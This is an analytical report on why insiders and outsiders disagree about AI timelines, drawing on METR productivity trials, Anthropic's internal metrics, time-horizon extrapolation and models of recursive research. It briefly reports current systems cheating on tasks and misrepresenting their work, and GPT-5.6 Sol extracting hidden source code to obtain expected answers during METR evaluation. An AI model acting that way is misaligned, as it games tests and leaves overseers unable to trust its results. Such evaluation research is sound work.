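More sceptical participants pointed to financial incentives. Frontier companies answer to investors, who like to hear about rapid progress, while academics answer to reviewers, who look for mistakes. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes the same pressure in biotechnology. Based on interviews with people involved in transplanting animal organs into humans, it argues that the same scientist can be uncertain as a researcher but make confident claims when seeking investment. A company's share price may rise at once, while investors and patients bear most of the harm if the promise fails.

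On this account, company staff should sound bolder in public than in private. But the participants in Field and colleagues' study were anonymous, and most of those at companies still saw a clear path, so they were probably not just advertising. Anonymity doesn't remove every financial influence, because owning valuable shares gives people a reason to believe in the company as well as to praise it.

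Commercial incentives also exist outside the frontier companies, but they don't seem to have the same effect there. The industry researchers in Field's 2025 survey were slightly less inclined than the academics to think existing methods could produce AGI. In the University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, people working in firms were more likely than those in universities to name hype as their main worry (7% compared with 4%). If money is the main cause of the divide, it must be because of financial conditions particular to frontier companies, such as their dependence on very large investments or the value of their shares.

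It is harder to say how incentives affect claims of danger. A warning can make a product sound powerful, but it can also frighten customers and invite regulation. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have been so successful, which suggests that alarm can attract attention as well as promises do. When company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, the security specialist John Strand told TechRadar (*Pacing the Frontier*) that he had been leaning towards seeing such calls as "purely performative". China's foreign ministry called them fearmongering. But if critics attribute both reassurance and alarm to self-interest, self-interest no longer helps predict which one someone will express.

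Several participants thought universities discourage bold claims. A professor said that academics who don't criticise an idea look as if they don't know enough. A PhD student said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being treated as a crackpot, and a company researcher said academics worry about losing their funding.

If academics are only keeping quiet, they should give their real views when asked anonymously. This fits the AI Impacts survey, which found no sign that academics are much less worried about extinction than industry researchers. But the academics in the interviews were anonymous too, and several still described major obstacles. Academic culture may therefore affect what people think about as well as what they say. One student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

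Company culture also influences researchers' views. All seven company researchers reported regular discussions of self-improving AI at work, and one was impressed by how openly the leaders raised their worries. People who regularly hear an idea from their managers may understand it better or just stop questioning it.

A few people's impressions of China hint that local culture matters more than money. Participants who knew the research community there reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, and one professor described Chinese AI companies as focused on selling useful applications. This is hard to explain by incentives or inside access alone, because those companies also have investors to impress and unreleased models to study.

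### What insiders can see

A former company researcher said that people inside the companies have seen first-hand how fast AI has improved. They remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and which objections turned out to be wrong. Much of this information is public, since anyone can compare an old model with a new one, but insiders also see systems that nobody outside has used. In November 2026, for example, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about models their companies had not released.

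People inside AI companies probably see new models some months before the public does. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. One company researcher assumed for planning purposes that the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, someone six months ahead sees models that can handle tasks nearly three times as long as public models can.

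An advantage of this size could explain why insiders and outsiders disagree about next year. It is a less convincing explanation for a lasting disagreement about 2100, because outsiders soon see the same systems, or better ones, and their views should then move towards the insiders'. Superforecasters in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did raise their expectations of AI after nine months of public progress, but sceptics and concerned people have disagreed for much longer.

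The lead could grow if companies stop releasing their best models. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to limit models that can do AI research to internal use, and only four expected a public release. The most common reasons for expecting internal use were that a release would help competitors and that companies need their limited computing power for their own research.

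Outsiders with privileged access could test how much inside information matters. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving external evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. If these evaluators changed their estimates substantially after seeing the systems, that would be good evidence that the disagreement comes from inside information. METR's reviewers have already seen some confidential material and agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its July models was low.

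### Former employees and dissenters

The four former company researchers have worked inside a frontier company but no longer depend on it for a salary. Their views are mixed, which fits all four explanations and so doesn't help to choose between them. The doubtful ones may have left because of their doubts, become more objective without a salary to protect, adopted the attitudes of their new colleagues, or missed the latest progress. Some may also still own shares in their former company.

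Resignations are only slightly more informative. Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested and remained alarmed, so his warning is hard to explain as an attempt to raise the company's value. But public resignations, like other voluntary statements, come mostly from people who are alarmed. LeCun worked at Meta for years without becoming alarmed, so inside access doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusion.

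The disagreements within each group are also hard to explain by employer alone. In 16 of the 25 interviews, participants doubted explosive growth because of technical limits. At most nine of the 16 were academics, so at least seven worked or had worked elsewhere. One company researcher expected gradual change that everybody could observe, and another thought a lack of data might limit progress. The professor who described academia's habit of criticism saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

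A study that followed individuals could separate the explanations much better. Researchers could ask people about AI before they start work at a frontier company, a few months later and again after they leave. If the companies attract people who already hold bold views, the first answers would be bold. If seeing unreleased systems causes those views, the answers should change soon after people first see the systems, and change more among staff with access than among colleagues in other departments.

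### Distance and certainty

Some sociologists of science would expect company researchers to be less certain than everyone else. Harry Collins, who spent decades studying physicists, says in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015) that in science "distance lends enchantment": the further people are from the work, "the more decisively perfect—or wrong—it looks". Scientists who run an experiment know how much judgement went into the result, which outsiders can't tell from the conclusion alone.

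In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argues that the relationship between uncertainty and distance from the production of knowledge is non-linear. As Brown and Michael explain his diagram, uncertainty is high among the people who produce the knowledge, low among those who use it (the "trough"), and high again among outsiders who object to the technology or prefer a rival one.

O'Donovan and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They conclude that their survey supports it and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. The evidence for this is thin. The researchers had a wide variety of worries, but people can disagree with each other while each being quite sure of their own answer. The survey also doesn't compare people who build the leading models with researchers further away, and most of its respondents were not in industry. On the use of public text and images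 to train AI, the researchers were less likely than the British public to answer "don't know" (5% compared with 25%).

In the interviews, by contrast, the people closest to the leading models were the most likely to see a clear path to automated research, and people further away were more divided.

One possible reason is that company researchers both produce and use AI, because they write much of their code with their own models. MacKenzie's account would then place them in two groups at once. Myanna Lahsen found that climate modellers' roles as producers and users of knowledge were similarly hard to separate, and that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings. Being close to a technology can therefore make people overconfident as well as cautious.

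Knowing today's models well is also different from knowing what comes after them. The company researcher who planned around a doubling every four months compared the arrival of self-improving AI to an event horizon, beyond which they couldn't see. Hassabis runs a frontier AI company but also refuses to give a p(doom). Such people may be confident about how to build more capable systems but very uncertain about how those systems will affect the world. The sociologists' claim could therefore be right about the consequences of automated research even if it is wrong about the path there.

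People at different distances from a technology may also draw on different memories. Brown and Michael found that people close to biotechnology research had learned from the disappointments of earlier treatments and were cautious about new ones such as stem cells. Academics in AI similarly remember decades of failed promises, whereas company researchers remember objections that proved wrong.

A direct test would ask people with different levels of access to the leading models what they expect and how uncertain they are. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel measures each panellist's own uncertainty, but it has too few members from frontier AI companies for a reliable comparison.

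## What engineers learn from working with AI systems

Engineers who use AI all day see where it fails. They also see how fast it has improved, as a former company researcher told Field and colleagues. But people can use a tool every day and still misjudge how much it helps them. METR has been testing this since early 2025, when a group of programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster.

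### The trial of early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

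Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result and offered them money for accuracy. The machine-learning experts included staff from frontier AI companies.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, predicting the result | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine-learning experts, predicting the result | 38% shorter |
| The developers, before starting | 24% shorter |
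| The developers, after finishing | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

A job that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, though they thought it had taken about 80. They were wrong about whether AI saved time, but they could tell long jobs from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each job would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

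Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Some found that the work took less effort with AI, which may be why it felt faster.

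The trial was small, and the true slowdown was plausibly anywhere from 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their projects very well, which left less room for AI to help. Becker and colleagues warned that people starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code might have gained a lot. The models in the trial are now several generations old, so the 19% figure doesn't tell us how AI affects programmers' speed today. The finding that people misjudged their own speed may hold for longer, since better models don't necessarily make people better at noticing how long they took.

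### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Neither result rules out a slowdown, since the plausible range runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

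A larger problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

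An experiment can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on each of six jobs and eight hours on each of the other four, reducing the total from 100 hours to 65, a saving of 35%. If the developer keeps those four jobs out of the experiment, researchers will measure a saving of only 5%.

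For this reason, METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true speed-up, though it considers them very weak evidence of its size. The refusals show that developers had come to value AI highly, but they don't show how much time it saved. Many developers in the first trial also liked their AI tools enough to keep using them.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids both kinds of refusal. All participants worked on speeding up the same program for fine-tuning an AI model (training it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

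This compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working alone. It also covers a single task with an obvious measure of success. But it is much better evidence of recent change than a developer's impression that the new model is faster, because the participants couldn't choose their model or their task.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Even an accurate sense of speed can mislead people about how much more they are achieving. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

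The answers can differ because AI changes which jobs people take on. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand, a twentyfold speed-up. But if the researcher would never have built the dashboard without AI, then AI hasn't saved them 19 hours. They have spent an hour and gained whatever the dashboard is worth, which may be very little.

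The answers about value may also be too high. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of its questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with the largest gains may have been more likely to do so.

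Records of people's work provide a partial check. In another study, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. METR used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, and compared this with the time each person had actively spent. The estimated times without AI were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time spent.

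The study treats these figures as a rough upper limit. The language model usually estimated longer times than people did for the same work, and staff used Claude Code only for jobs where they expected it to help. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done, even if every job was worth doing. The staff who estimated their own savings gave lower figures than the language model did, so an automated measure can overestimate savings too.

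The person with the largest estimated time saving ran more than two agents at once, on average. An experiment that times tasks one by one could miss the benefit of working this way. The benefit is also harder for people to judge, because they may be doing something unrelated while an agent works.

### What counts of code leave out

Other researchers have counted what programmers produce instead of asking them how fast they feel. Becker and colleagues cite earlier studies of real programming work in which AI raised output by 14% to 51%, measured in lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests (proposed changes to a project).

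These counts can rise without programmers achieving more. AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or developers may split one large change into several small ones. Becker and colleagues therefore timed tasks that the developers had defined in advance. When the developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for tasks forecast to take the same time, but they took longer to finish them.

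The research group Epoch AI compared the time engineers spent on the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with an estimate of how long it would have taken them without AI. It warns that the difference overstates the productivity gain, because some of the code might not have been worth writing by hand.

Even when all the extra code is useful, the finished product may not arrive much sooner. Suppose a new version of a program takes ten days, five for coding and five for deciding what to build, reviewing changes and testing. If AI makes only the coding five times as fast, each version takes six days, so the team can release about 1.7 times as many versions in the same period. Programmers would experience the fivefold gain directly, but would have to look at the whole project to see the smaller overall gain. A forecaster who expects AI to accelerate its own development therefore needs to know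 what share of AI research it can speed up as much as coding.

### What the companies measure

Anthropic has published several figures on its use of AI in research and development. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, cite two of them in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). METR researcher Kwa (2026) discusses two more.

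| Indicator at Anthropic | Change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Who writes the code |
| Share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | How much work staff delegate |
| Approved code per contributor per day | Eight times the 2021–2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Volume of code |
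| Median employee's estimate of their own output | Four times the level without AI in March 2026 | Felt productivity |

The first indicator, the share of code written by AI, can overstate how much AI speeds up engineers' work. If AI writes 80% of the code, engineers may still spend most of their day deciding what it should write and checking the result. Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with little value.

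The share of work done under only high-level supervision is more directly relevant to automated research because it covers whole pieces of work, and it rose very quickly. But that 26% of the work may account for less than 26% of the value, because staff probably hand over the easiest jobs first. The rise could reflect staff trusting the models more as well as the models becoming more capable. Even in August, about three-quarters of the work was not done this way.

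OpenAI and Google give no such figures but describe similarly broad use. OpenAI says its staff use AI in practically every part of the company, and Google says its staff use it in almost all their work on code, technical design and research ideas. These statements show how widely staff have adopted AI but not how much work they give it, since an engineer who asks it one question and one who delegates a week's work would both count as users.

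### From eight times the code to research progress

Fortune (2026) reported that engineers were "shipping roughly eight times as much code" per quarter as before 2025. Research does not speed up by the same factor, because coding is only part of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes research from engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing a model's training.

Kwa estimates the effect on a researcher's total output with a standard economic model. If *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time that the researcher spent coding before AI, total output rises by a factor of

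*U* = *M*^β.

Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI speeds up nothing else. Eight times as much code then yields 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much output. The estimate hardly changes if coding and other work can substitute for each other more or less easily than this model assumes. If they substitute easily, for example, researchers would spend more time coding, so the amount of code they write per hour must have risen less than eightfold.

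The result depends more on whether a line of code is as useful as it was before. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, a rough figure from METR's first trial, then eight times as much code is equivalent to about 4.4 times as much. With that adjustment, a version of Kwa's model in which AI speeds up unimportant code the most gives a gain of about two times. His central estimate is about 2.5 times, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

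Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times in the following quarter. Longer code probably can't explain all of this growth. Kwa thinks AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025, and newer models don't seem to use much more code for the same task than earlier ones did.

AI progress also depends on the computing power available for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which the pace of progress is proportional to

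(researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require making them about 3.5 times as productive.

### Staff surveys in system cards

Companies usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic has included staff surveys in some of these. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview was a poll of 130 people on the messaging service Slack. Besides the small sample, METR criticised the framing of the Opus 4.6 survey and pointed out how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

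The fourfold gain that staff reported for March 2026 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Mythos system card. There Anthropic says that AI's effect on its overall progress is "well short of" a sustained doubling and the gains are mostly in engineering. Under Greenblatt's formula, a true fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 2.1.

Anthropic argues that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observes, or roughly 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this and offers a guess of about five times instead. As its full title says, the author would expect powerful AI much sooner if the staff estimate were correct. The same survey answer can therefore support a forecast of modest or dramatic acceleration, depending on how much the forecaster thinks labour matters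 in AI research.

METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they survey managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more objectively than the employees using the tools.

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve. METR did this at Anthropic over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, using internal performance data, staffing and computing figures, surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

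This assessment is better evidence of faster research than any count of code, because it measures the result. But it is much less precise than "twice as fast" suggests, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the restriction to well-defined tasks. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

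### How Andrej Karpathy changed his mind

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, is one practitioner whose public views have closely followed his own work. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI agents did not yet work well enough to act like employees. He said they couldn't keep learning from experience or use a computer reliably, among other faults, and he expected fixing them all to take about a decade.

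Karpathy had just written nanochat, a small open-source version of a system like ChatGPT, and had found coding agents of little use. The code was unusual, and the agents kept defaulting to standard solutions that appeared many times in their training data. He preferred to write the code himself with autocomplete.

In January 2026 he wrote that in November he had done about 80% of his coding by hand or with autocomplete, but by December he was leaving about 80% of it to agents. He called this the biggest change to his way of working in roughly two decades of programming. In March he let an agent experiment on nanochat for about two days. The agent found around 20 improvements, which together reduced the time needed to train a model to a set standard by about 11%.

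Karpathy changed his view because newer agents succeeded at work he knew well. His experience is good evidence of progress because the project was the same and he had no obvious wish to be proved wrong. It also shows how quickly a practitioner's description can go out of date. His October account of coding agents was based on careful, recent use, but by January it no longer described how he worked.

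Karpathy's ten-year forecast covered continual learning and other abilities besides programming, so better coding agents make it look too cautious only if those abilities improve as quickly. In January he still found that agents made wrong assumptions without checking them and wrote needlessly complicated code. He could learn from working with agents what they lacked, but not how long it would take to fix.

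### How far to trust hands-on experience

Engineers are most reliable about failures they have seen. The developers in METR's first trial complained that AI lacked knowledge of their projects' unwritten conventions, and the recordings showed them spending time on corrections. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, a more recent system, can't complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. They also note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. An engineer who catches a model doing this has direct evidence of its present behaviour, which forecasters can use when assessing the risk of misalignment.

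One person's failure to get a result from an AI system is weak evidence that the system can't produce it, because someone else may get it with better instructions, more attempts or a model released the following month.

Engineers also learn from daily work how much effort it takes to use AI in a real organisation, which benchmarks often leave out. In preliminary tests on some of the projects from the first trial, Becker and colleagues found that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the main part of a task right but typically left out documentation or important tests, so a developer still had work to do before the project could accept the code. Engineers who have often had to finish such work have good reason to expect AI's economic effects to lag behind its test scores.

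Engineers are less reliable about how much AI systems help, partly because the jobs they remember may be unusual. A programmer can test an AI's work within minutes, while a biologist may have to wait weeks for an experiment. Within programming, the same tool might save a newcomer days on a small project and slow down somebody who has maintained a large one for years. Neither can safely generalise from their own work to AI research, let alone to the whole economy.

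Impressions of progress have a similar weakness unless people write them down at the time. In METR's survey, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. But respondents gave both figures in 2026, when they already knew how much the tools had improved. METR's first trial, which covered nearly the same period as the earlier figure, found that experienced developers believed AI had sped them up when it had not. Asking the same people every year, as METR hopes to do, would show whether gains rise as they remember, though repeating the same task with each new model would be better still.

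Even an accurate record of these gains would mainly help in estimating how soon more capable systems might arrive, and would be little help in judging whether people could control them.

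## From present engineering to future capability

A programmer who watches an AI agent finish a day's work in an hour learns something about present systems. To reach a high estimate of long-run risk from there, a forecaster must also accept that the remaining engineering obstacles will be overcome, that AI progress will accelerate as a result, and that the systems it produces will be dangerous. Someone can accept the first claim without accepting the other two. The first claim has the most direct evidence, because METR has measured how AI systems' abilities have grown since 2019.

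### How METR measures time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Task length here means the time a skilled human needs, not the time the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs up to 30 times as fast.

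The team timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. These people made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the team fitted a curve to each model's results:

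P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

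GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in April 2025. On Kwa and colleagues' trend line, the horizon doubles every 207 days. At that rate, it would have reached about five hours by February 2026. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours.

Horizons have grown faster than the original trend. Using a larger set of tasks, METR estimated in January 2026 that horizons had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months.

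### From three hours to a working month

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is a good starting point for an extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a working month, or 167 hours, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so an AI system with this horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as they do.

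Getting from 3.1 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/3.1), or about 5.75, doublings.

| If the horizon doubles every | Time needed from May 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17 months | October 2027 |
| 4 months | 23 months | April 2028 |
| 7 months | 40 months | September 2029 |

The dates also depend on the success rate required. In Kwa and colleagues' data, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. If that ratio holds and horizons double every four months, models will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success eight to ten months before they reach it at 80%.

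*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes this gap. One reason could be that longer tasks offer more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task. It will complete 48% of seven-hour tasks and 81% of two-hour tasks, but it will reach 99% only on tasks of about six minutes or less. A 50% success rate may be enough for a company that can easily check the work and try again, but a bank that lets an agent move customers' money will want far more than 99%. METR doesn't publish horizons at that level because measuring them would take many more tasks.

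*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend to a working year of 2,000 hours, 3.6 doublings beyond a working month. It presents the resulting dates as conditional on the trend continuing, and its error bands reflect the choice of models but not the choice of tasks.

### Measurements at the edge of the scale

The newest models are close to the limit of what METR can measure. METR considers estimates of 50% horizons above 16 hours unreliable, and when it updated its tasks in January, it acknowledged that relatively few were still too hard for the latest models (METR, 2026).

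When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings, so the choice of how to count cheating could shift a forecast by over a year and a half.

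Longer tasks would help, but they take a lot of work to create. Having three people each attempt 20 month-long tasks would take about 10,000 hours, four times as long as all the human attempts in the original study. A trend can therefore continue past the point where anyone can confirm it.

The scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

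According to Import AI, the time horizon of the best models grew from four minutes in 2023 to 40 minutes in 2024. Some of that increase may have been easier than it looked, but that can't explain the later growth to 12 hours by early 2026.

Kwa and colleagues expect training models to act as agents, and eventually the automation of AI research, to speed up the pace, while slower growth in computing power could reduce it. Part of the recent speed may also be temporary, because companies have been shifting computing power into reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, its computing power can't keep growing faster than the total.

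### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score the results. Most jobs have neither feature and often involve other people. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

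Forecasts depend heavily on whether models' horizons on real work are shorter than on test tasks by a constant factor or grow more slowly. If they are a tenth as long, they lag by about 3.3 doublings, which delays every date by 13 months if horizons double every four months. If horizons on real work double only every 14 months, the 80% horizon won't reach a month until 2033, even if it starts from the same 3.1 hours. Kwa and colleagues' results favour a constant lag, but even their messier tasks were tidier than most jobs.

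METR's human times also come from people who were new to the task. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. If this ratio applied to longer work, a task that takes a newcomer 167 hours, or one working month, would take an experienced insider 9 to 33 hours. An AI system with a one-month horizon might then replace one to four days of an established employee's work.

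Some recent evidence also comes from real work. METR found in follow-up research that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

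These results are a reason to expect later dates than those in the table. They are a weaker reason to think the obstacles are permanent, because some recently documented weaknesses have already shrunk. Models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to improve at a complex board game even after 30 attempts with a notepad for recording lessons. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten games.

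### Returns to research effort

Time horizons in the table already grow exponentially, so progress would accelerate only if the doubling time shrank. Chan and colleagues examine how this could happen if AI systems took over the research that improves AI. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips can take years to manufacture.

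If AI systems were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models, the automated workforce could be equivalent to 20 million researchers, although the true number could be ten times higher or lower. This figure is based on Chan and colleagues' estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a working day.

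Adding researchers doesn't increase progress proportionally, because they duplicate each other's work and the easiest discoveries come first. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles each time research labour doubles.

Once research is fully automated, better software adds research labour without anyone having to hire more people, either by making each AI researcher cheaper to run or by making it more capable. Suppose that doubling software quality doubles the effective workforce. If *r* is above 1, the larger workforce then more than doubles the quality again, which expands the workforce by even more, so each round is faster than the last. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is below 1, new ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows.

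The underlying equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ,

where *A* is software quality and *E* is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour adds to the speed of research, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *E* is proportional to *A*, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

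Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The average values of λ and β are 1.40 and 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

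The table compares this with the same calculation for two lower values of *r*, keeping β at 1.01 for the lowest.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the previous one | Time for nine doublings | Final pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 76 months | 0.3 times |
| 1 | The same | 41 months | The same |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 11 times |

The data don't rule out the lower values. The 90% ranges for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third lies entirely above 1.

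The central estimates could also be biased. They come from years in which computing power and software improved together, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra computing power. That would make *r* too high for a period when computing power grows slowly. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, which could make *r* too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting papers' authors, which could bias the result in either direction.

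The 17 months also begin only when AI research is fully automated, which it isn't yet. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This suggests that partial automation already helps, but a one-off doubling in speed is different from a process that keeps speeding itself up.

### What could hold the feedback back

Even a high value of *r* wouldn't produce this acceleration if researchers ran short of another input. Computing power is the most obvious candidate, because a million AI researchers would all need to run experiments. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data point to two different outcomes. Software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it might if small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. Researchers already make some predictions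 of this kind from very small models, but nobody knows how far the method extends.

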